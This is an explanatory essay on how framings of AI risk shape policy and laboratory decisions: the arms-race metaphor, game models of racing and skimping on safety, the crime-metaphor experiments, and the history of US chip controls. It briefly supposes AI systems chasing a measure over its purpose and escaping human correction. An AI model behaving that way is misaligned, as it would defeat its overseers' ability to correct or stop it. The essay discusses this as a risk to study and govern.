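# How metaphors and framings of AI risk help or hinder action: arms races, alignment taxes and extinction

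## What frames and metaphors are, and how they can change a decision

The framing of AI risk is how people describe the dangers of artificial intelligence, including which danger they put first, whom they blame for it and what they compare it to. Officials and company heads describe an arms race with China, engineers call safety a tax on performance, and some researchers and executives warn of human extinction. Critics say such words push governments and laboratories towards bad decisions, while defenders answer that nobody would act without them. Both sides assume that wording can change a decision. Psychologists have tested part of that assumption, with mixed results.

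### The basic terms

A frame is a way of describing an issue that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what somebody should do about it. Describing AI development as a contest that one country must win is a frame. A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, so that assumptions about the second carry over to the first. "Alignment tax" is a metaphor because the extra money a company spends to make its system behave as intended is not literally a tax.

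A carried assumption is something a metaphor implies without anyone stating it. For example, calling AI development a race implies that someone will eventually win, because races have finish lines, but AI development may not have one. A meme is a short phrase or idea that spreads by repetition. One meme from AI safety circles is "there is no fire alarm", which expresses the view that there will never be a clear signal from which everyone learns at once that it is time to act.

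These categories overlap ("arms race" is a metaphor, a frame and by now more or less a meme), and the academic terms are no clearer. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes frames in thought (stored knowledge of how a kind of event usually goes), frames that particular words evoke, and frames in messages. Disputes about AI risk are mostly about frames in messages and whether they become frames in people's thought.

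Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because a system that learns to score well on some measure may pursue the measure instead of the purpose behind it. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual worry about AI is that very capable systems will pursue goals nobody intended and that people will be unable to correct them or switch them off.

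### The four functions of a frame

In *Framing* (1993), an often-cited paper, the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. In his account, a complete frame defines a problem, diagnoses a cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters who used it picked out foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

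Here is an invented sentence about AI: "Red tape at home is letting a hostile dictatorship catch up with us in AI, and we must clear it away." It presents a shrinking American lead as the problem, domestic regulation as the cause and deregulation as the remedy. The words "hostile dictatorship" express a moral judgement. A listener can dispute each part separately, for example by agreeing that the lead is shrinking but blaming a shortage of electricity.

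The sentence also leaves out the possibility that the two countries could agree to slow down, and such omissions matter a good deal. Entman pointed to the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which news coverage presented two options, war soon or sanctions first with war likely later. Political leaders had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Critics who did argue for it got little coverage and so won few supporters, and politicians therefore felt no pressure to consider it. Drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, Entman added that once a frame is built into a standard term, anyone who uses a different term risks losing credibility or confusing people.

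Whether a frame helps or hinders therefore depends on who is acting and what they want to achieve, so any judgment of a frame has to specify both. The race frame may help an official who wants money for chip factories but hinder a diplomat in the same government who wants a joint limit on dangerous AI projects. The actor may be the public voting and answering polls, a policymaker writing rules and budgets, a laboratory setting a release schedule, or a researcher choosing what to study. A message can alarm voters without changing the laboratory's schedule.

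### From a word to a decision

If a phrase does change a decision, it has to get through four steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Somebody adopts the phrase. Dated speeches, laws, company documents or research agendas are enough to establish this uptake.
2. The phrase carries assumptions to its audience. The evidence has to come from listeners, because an analyst can read an implication into a word that nobody else notices.
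3. The assumptions change what people believe or prefer. Showing this takes an experiment in which chance decides who reads which wording, ideally with a neutral wording for comparison.
4. A decision follows that would otherwise have gone differently. Minutes, drafts, participants' testimony and comparison with similar bodies that used other words can all support this, though they seldom settle it.

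Uptake is much the easiest of the four to document, but it doesn't show that a phrase changed a decision. A minister who has already decided to subsidise chipmakers, perhaps for the sake of jobs, may start talking about a race because the word wins support for the policy. A third event, such as a rival's breakthrough, may also have led to both the decision and the phrase. Entman also cautioned that the frames researchers detect in a text may have no influence on its readers, whose existing ideas can lead them to overlook or reject what the text emphasises.

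*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), which reports the best-known experiments on metaphor, opens with Ronald Reagan's "war on drugs" of the 1980s. The campaign brought longer mandatory sentences, and the American incarceration rate has since more than quadrupled. This history doesn't show whether the metaphor changed policy, because frightened voters could just as well have supported the same sentences under any other name.

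### The crime experiments

Wording can change people's choices. In a classic problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, 72% of participants chose a programme that would save 200 people out of 600 over a gamble with the same expected result. When the psychologists described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. The effects of metaphor are subtler, and the evidence for them is weaker.

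Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and "lurking in" it, and half read that crime was a virus infecting the city and "plaguing" it. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. Each student then wrote what Addison should do. The researchers had earlier asked 28 other people how to deal with a literal beast or a literal virus. Those who imagined a beast all wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, and those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop the spread. This small survey is direct evidence of what people associate with each word.

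The proposals for Addison ran along the same lines. Among students who had read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement (more police, more jails, harsher penalties), against 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest proposed social reform. Four online experiments followed:

- With only a single word changed, "beast" or "virus", the gap was 71% to 54%.
- When people merely wrote down a synonym for one of the two words and then read a report without it, the gap vanished (64% and 65%). The word seems to work only when it describes crime.
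- When people chose a topic to investigate further, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group picked the police or the prisons.
- When the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, the choice of topic no longer differed reliably. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor colours how readers take in what comes after it.

In the first experiment, only 3% of participants named the metaphor as influential, while most named the statistics. Yet the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points in two of the online experiments, whereas Republicans differed from other participants by only about 8 points. Two years later, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported that the metaphor still had an effect when people chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own.

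Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that the earlier studies had no neutral version of the text, so it was unclear which metaphor was influencing readers. They also objected that the report contained other figurative phrases ("defense systems have weakened") that might reinforce either metaphor. They ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, with a version that called crime "a problem" and versions without the supporting phrases. The metaphor had no effect in any of them. The fourth experiment analysed data from 1,026 people, enough to detect a small effect. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant the strongest preference for enforcement, its averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral text.

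In the two experiments that asked for preferences before and after, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whatever the wording. Comparing two metaphors without a neutral text cannot detect such a shift.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), where they argued that one of the answer options had changed its meaning. People rated neighbourhood watch programmes as leaning slightly towards enforcement in 2011, but as closer to social reform by 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that answer and pooled the relevant part of the fourth Dutch-American experiment with a new experiment of their own. Enforcement was then chosen by 34.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor. Under the old classification, virus readers in the same pooled data chose enforcement more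 often than beast readers. The new ratings support the reclassification, but the effect is not robust, because its direction depends on how one answer is classified.

In their better test, which dropped the ambiguous option, 521 people chose between street patrols and school reform. In the beast group 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in a hundred. Among Republicans 70.7% chose patrols, compared with 48.8% of Democrats. The metaphor's effect was therefore about a third as large as the gap between the parties, whereas in 2011 it had seemed about twice as large as that gap.

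FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) as a success for the main effect. A single metaphor can probably shift survey answers by a few points, perhaps seven or eight, though under some conditions it has no measurable effect. The 2011 gaps look like the top of the range. In their 2024 review, Flusberg and colleagues, including Thibodeau, call linguistic framing powerful but its effects "not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. The crime studies measured what people wrote or ticked within minutes of reading one paragraph. This is evidence about preferences, but none of the studies followed participants as far as a real decision.

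### Metaphors in the making of AI policy

The material on that last step is historical. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, traces the influence of metaphors through five stages in the life of a technology.

Metaphors first matter at the invention stage. The phrase "computer on wheels" may have helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. By contrast, Soviet ideologues in the early 1950s denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Soviet researchers came to treat computers as tools to think with rather than as thinking machines. At the second stage, metaphors affect who studies a technology's effects. The analogy between software code and legal text, for example, drew lawyers into the study of software. At the third stage, metaphors help put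 an issue on the regulatory agenda or keep it off. Campaigners who emphasized gruesome injuries won support for bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but the same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots".

Once policymakers are drafting rules, the label they choose for AI can affect which policy instruments they consider. If an AI system is a "product", product safety law seems to fit, but it does not cover risks that arise while a company is still developing the system. Metaphors can also influence the final stage, legislation and court cases. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called these systems "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Others compare the systems to an art inspector who only takes measurements, which would imply that no infringement took place.

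Maas's clearest example of a metaphor shaping an institution is "cyberspace". For over a decade the American military treated the internet as another domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and space. He links this to the military's larger role in cybersecurity and to the creation of US Cyber Command. The link is plausible, but the military had other reasons to want such a command, and we can't test what would have happened without the metaphor. Many of his other examples also rest on scholars' interpretations. For measured effects he cites the 2011 crime study, noting that most people still preferred enforcement even after reading about crime as a virus.

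Maas also collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups.

| Group | What the analogies describe | Example | Where it directs a policymaker's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box | Opacity, missing accountability |
| Operation | How AI works | Optimisation process | Systems that pursue the wrong target |
| Relation | How people relate to AI | Frontier | Novelty, danger and opportunity, little oversight |
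| Function | How people use AI | Critical strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Geopolitics, races between states, proliferation |
| Impact | Unintended risks and benefits | Driver of existential risk | Alignment, whether to pause development |

Each analogy also draws attention away from something. "Black box" suits a system nobody can explain, but it can hide the people who chose what the system would do. Maas declines to rank the 55 analogies. He thinks a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That may be too generous, since he also warns that an analogy can suggest a technology has characteristics it lacks.

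The race frame belongs with the strategic assets and the extinction warnings with the impacts, but the alignment tax has no entry. Research on the vocabulary of AI safety is thin. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a blog survey of recent studies, found no academic metaphor analysis of terms such as "guardrails" or "alignment". It does describe work by Cheng and colleagues, who collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over twelve months. How warm and competent a person's metaphor made AI seem predicted how far that person trusted and used it. The blog treats this as evidence that metaphors can manipulate trust, but trust could just as easily shape the metaphor, since someone who already trusts a chatbot is more likely to call it a friend.

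## The race frame: what it assumes and when it makes itself true

People who call AI development a race usually mean a contest that one side must win, either between the United States and China or between a handful of companies. The metaphor implies that there is a finish line, that whoever reaches it first gets a prize, that everyone can see who the rivals are, and that anything that slows a competitor down, including safety work, makes it more likely to lose. Critics dispute the finish line and the prize, but the frame worries them because they mostly accept that safety work slows development.

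### The four assumptions

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan promised that America would win "just like we won the space race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) respond that the space race ended with the Moon landing, whereas military AI is a continuing build-up of capabilities with no such endpoint. They argue that a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, by destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or by threatening annihilation, which is presumably not what most people who talk of winning mean.

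Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the winner would keep its lead, because knowledge spreads to rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. A leader who speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print advanced chips, but these leads depend more on factories and tacit know-how than on ideas.

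The harder case for Arbel and Tokson is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If each improvement sped up the next, a lead of a few months could become impossible to close, and the race would have a finish line after all. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the possibility more seriously and suggests that we may already be seeing its early stages in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do. So whether there is a finish line depends on how the technology develops, and pointing out that "race" is a metaphor doesn't settle it.

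The race frame's assumption of known rivals gets too little attention. CEPA, a think tank, notes that experts can cite many statistics on AI strength but there is little agreement about which ones matter, so someone who picks them selectively can support almost any story about who is ahead.

Some of the better evidence that hurrying reduces safety comes from outside AI. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so hurrying can evidently be deadly even without a foreign rival.

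### Arms race, commercial race, race to superintelligence

The word "race" covers several kinds of contest. In an arms race, states build up weapons against each other. In a commercial race, companies compete for customers, researchers and revenue. In a race to superintelligence, states or companies try to be first to build a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. An argument about one of these may not apply to the others.

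The best-known objection to the phrase "AI arms race" concerns military spending. Scharre quotes the scholar Heather Roff, who wrote that the framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries", and adds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. He then applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires simultaneous abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies.

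The United States and China arguably meet the last two conditions, but in Scharre's view their military spending isn't growing fast enough to count as an arms race. Defence budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on defence research on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its defence budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have increased the whole budget by less than 1%. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition" over which military can put the technology to use.

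This shows less than the title of Scharre's article suggests. He thinks the countries are caught in a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, the other responds, and both may end up worse off. For example, Germany took up chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. Scharre worries that states could similarly automate their forces to keep up with each other until wars move too fast for anyone to control. He grants that the biologists' looser sense of "arms race", in which predator and prey keep adapting to each other, fits this danger quite well.

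The spending test also doesn't cover the other two contests. Most investment in AI is private and doesn't go into weapons, so it makes sense to leave it out of Wallace's calculation, but leaving it out doesn't show that nobody is racing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers, constrained only by money and physical limits.

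### A model of skimping on safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the race to superintelligence as a game. It works as follows:

1. There are *n* teams. Chance gives each a capability *c*, with every value between 0 and *µ* equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore cost speed by assumption.
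4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The enmity *e* runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When *µ* is large, the teams' abilities usually differ so much that dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

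Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity mean less safety.

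If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut more corners than strong ones, and a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader then sets *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, which is the most care it can take without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut corners and overtake it. The table applies these formulas to four cases.

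| Teams | Enmity *e* | Weight of skill *µ* | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every case. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on enmity and on how much skill matters, as the second and third rows show. A leader who learns that it is far ahead can take full safety precautions without losing the race, but on average the added risk in close contests outweighs this benefit.

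This matters for race talk because a speech claiming that a rival is only months behind gives information about capability and probably raises enmity too. The model does not cover false information, but a leader who wrongly believed a rival was close would also cut safety.

In the model, an enmity of 1 means that a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. Three of the table's four rows assume this, which is hard to accept if the disaster is human extinction. The model also begins with every team already racing, so we can't use it to learn whether talk could start a race that would not otherwise have happened.

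### When talk of a race can start one

In a simple invented game, two states each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. If one or both race, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that subtracts 100 from each state's payoff.

If the other state is racing, racing is always better, because 5 is more than 0 and the risk of disaster is there either way. If the other state is holding, racing yields 10 − 100*p* and holding yields 6, so racing is better only when *p* is below 4%. Below 4%, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held. Race rhetoric cannot change the outcome in that case, because neither state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

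Above 4%, a state does best by holding if the other holds and by racing if the other races. Both outcomes are stable, and expectations decide between them. With *p* at 10%, each state faces these payoffs:

| | The other holds | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 6 | −10 |
| Race | 0 | −5 |

Let *q* be the probability a state gives to the other's racing. Racing is then worth −5*q* on average, and holding is worth 6 − 16*q*, so the state should race only if *q* is above 6/11, or about 55%. A government that puts *q* at 50% will hold. If speeches claiming that the rival is racing raise its estimate to 60%, it will race, and the rival, seeing this, will race too. The rival is then racing, as the speeches claimed, and each state gets −5 instead of the 6 it would have got if both had held.

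Talk of total victory can also make officials expect a larger prize from racing. If they come to believe that a lone racer would get 30 instead of 10, the risk below which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does rises from 4% to 24%. At a risk of 10%, that change turns a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma.

The game depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer added a separate 10% risk, holding would be the better choice even against a racing rival (−10 versus −14), and speeches about the rival's intentions would no longer change that choice. Anyone who thinks race talk is dangerous because it makes itself true must therefore believe that joining a race adds fairly little to the existing danger.

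### Self-interest and a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller game of this kind to answer critics who say that no state would agree to stop. A leading state and a lagging state each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Pausing is safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on the leader's head start, the size of the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control. This harm is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, and unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let it exceed 1.

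Four situations are possible. In "Safe Harmony", both states fear disaster enough to pause. In "Preemption", they fear disaster less than they fear the rival's victory, so both race. In "Trust", a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the invented game above 4%. In "Subversion", the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

Their formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If its rival races, the harm must reach about 8.9 times that value before pausing is better. Between those thresholds, the better choice depends on what each state expects the other to do. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and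 5.9. A purely self-interested government could therefore favour a moratorium, but only if it believed something like the 15%.

The weakest part of Roussel and colleagues' paper is its evidence that governments are coming to believe this. It cites open letters, polls, the new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor and leave out elections, and that a pause might fail because nobody could verify it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

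Rendall and colleagues identify three risks that a race poses even to a state that cares only about its own security. First, the state might lose. Second, the race might cause a war. Nobody can count AI systems the way one counts missiles, so both sides could expect to win a confrontation, and a state that feared a sudden shift in power might strike early. The factories in Taiwan that make a large share of the world's advanced chips would add to the tension. Third, the winner might lose control of its system, in which case everyone loses. They consider this risk possibly the worst of the three, and by far the least familiar in the study of international relations.

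They are fairly sceptical of preventive war because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They point out that the same disbelief also leads states to underestimate the danger of losing control.

One of their remedies is for states to share alignment research even with rivals, since no state gains when a rival loses control. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union on devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the invented game, however, sharing could also encourage racing. If shared research cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 3%, a mutual race would do far less damage (each state would get 2 instead of −5), but racing would become the better choice whatever the rival did.

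### The risks of talking and the risks of racing

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh drew an early distinction between the dangers of race rhetoric and those of an actual race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They named two risks: incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They did not call the rhetoric baseless, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership.

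Separating race talk from actual racing matters because talk alone can cause some harms. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race frame makes deregulation look necessary when it is one policy option among several, and that it gives laboratories an excuse for neglecting safety. Both effects can occur even if China isn't racing. Actual racing causes the harms that Rendall and colleagues describe, whatever the people involved call it.

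Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. One country invests more because it thinks it is in a race, the other sees the investment as hostile and responds, and each round then seems to confirm that the race was real all along. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, notes that us-against-them language wins government support for AI but also gives China a reason to join the race.

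How far any of this has happened depends largely on China. Rendall and colleagues say that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later judgement that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the race narrative, with much of the lobbying coming from the technology industry. Washington's conduct is mixed too, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. This is a company's plan, not a state's, but an American official could understandably see little difference.

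The idea that American talk of an AI race fulfils itself is plausible but unproven. Neither Rendall and colleagues nor Arbel and Tokson identify a Chinese decision that such talk caused, and American data centres and chip restrictions might provoke Beijing even if no American politician ever used the word "race". History offers some support for the idea. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, Haydn Belfield and a co-author point to the nuclear competition, where fears of a rival's capabilities could be overblown and states risked arming in ways that poorly suited their situation.

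### The Space Race and the reply from competition

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays from a Cambridge University project that challenge the idea of a zero-sum contest. Verity Harding, who directs the project and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the arms race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). She argues that because nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule left is not to slow down and not to help anyone else. The economist Diane Coyle adds that for middle powers the metaphor turns a national interest in AI into a matter of choosing sides. Martha Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur, wants the industry to learn from aviation, where safety is an essential part of the job.

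Harding prefers to compare AI with the Space Race because it shows how diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into a rules-based framework. The Strategist's *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* also recalls that the contest led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but notes that the Space Race had clear milestones and AI has none. The Space Race is therefore a poor match by Harding's own finish-line test, and the White House uses the same comparison to argue for winning. Harding can still fairly use it to show that rivals can agree on rules while they are competing, even if the analogy fails in other respects.

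One could reply to all these critics that the competitive pressure is real whatever anyone calls it. The researcher Katja Grace, who has long argued that AI is not clearly an arms race, concedes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that the people involved say they are racing and are going fast, and that pointing this out is "a fair response". But she questions the prize, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor, which can be true even if everyone is doing it.

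Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also defended racing on safety grounds in 2024, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on alignment when the danger was greatest. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not strike first and that the United States would use its lead for safety. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a wide gap makes the leader safer, but if both sides sprint, the gap could just as well end up narrow.

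Arbel and Tokson accept that normal competitive pressure would remain if governments dropped the race metaphor. They expect that laboratories would weigh safety against speed more carefully, if only to avoid liability, but the V-22 crash shows that ordinary deadlines can do a lot of harm on their own. If the companies or states are in a prisoner's dilemma, changing the metaphor won't get them out of it. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by making firms pay for the accidents they cause or by getting the sides to agree on limits that each can check.

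## How the race frame entered policy and laboratory strategy

American officials and technology executives took up the race frame over about eight years, beginning with their reading of China's New Generation AI Development Plan. The State Council published the plan in 2017, with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* treats this as fairly ordinary industrial policy. The plan's target for the Chinese AI industry in 2030 is about $190 billion in today's dollars, while the data company Statista projects an American market of $224 billion that year, so China could meet its target and still trail the United States.

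Many Americans read the plan as a challenge. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

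The Transformer article draws on *When the chips are down*, a 2026 study of industry rhetoric that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. They argue that technology companies used the story of a race with China to push for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Some of the people who told it were sincere, and some wanted contracts or investment returns. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded two of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy.

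### From the 2017 plan to the chip controls

Mark Zuckerberg made early use of the race frame to argue against regulation. In 2018, facing senators after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, he warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Zuckerberg's prepared notes made a similar argument against breaking up Facebook. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited competition with China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though it might have risen without their lobbying.

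In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls this a decisive shift, because the controls directly targeted the computing power behind the most advanced AI. More restrictions followed in 2023 and 2024.

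There is better evidence than usual that particular ideas reached the people who decided on the chip controls. Transformer cites a WIRED report that credits the key work to a few people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission.

Transformer attributes the controls partly to the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain an irreversible advantage. But it also says that senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came after the first controls. The belief therefore explains the later tightening better than the original decision, for which concern about Chinese weapons might have been enough.

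### The race as an argument against regulation

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, describes "AI nationalism" spreading from witnesses to senators. Industry representatives first connected lightly regulated development with American values, and several senators then made the same connection. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, agreed that "something needs to be done" but warned against copying China's state-driven rules. The senators may already have held these opinions, so the order of speaking is only weak evidence of influence.

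In 2024 opponents of a California bill, SB 1047, used the race argument against its requirement that companies safety-test their most powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message he objected mainly that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

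By March 2025, when companies advised the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan, they could cite competition with China in support of almost any request. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every policy proposal. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data. Looser copyright rules might help American companies compete, but OpenAI would want them even if China had no AI industry.

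OpenAI also proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and argued that a "patchwork" of AI regulations could undermine American leadership. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. In its submission, Anthropic asked the government to remove procedural barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model quickly.

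The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its first line says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up infrastructure projects and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. Much of this matched what AI companies had asked for. They may have persuaded the administration, or they may have asked for what they expected it to grant.

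### Opposite policies from the same frame

Both administrations believed that the United States was racing China, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions about chips. Biden's officials saw it as a race to AGI. They thought the winner would keep its advantage and that advanced chips were the bottleneck, so they tried to stop China from getting them.

Several of Trump's advisers don't think AGI is near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, the United States wins by exporting its technology. Sacks thought it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

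Each company's version of the race suited its business. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which would have to compete with any model trained on those chips, wanted tighter controls. Both companies may be sincere, but an official's belief in the race is not enough to predict whether they will restrict exports or promote them.

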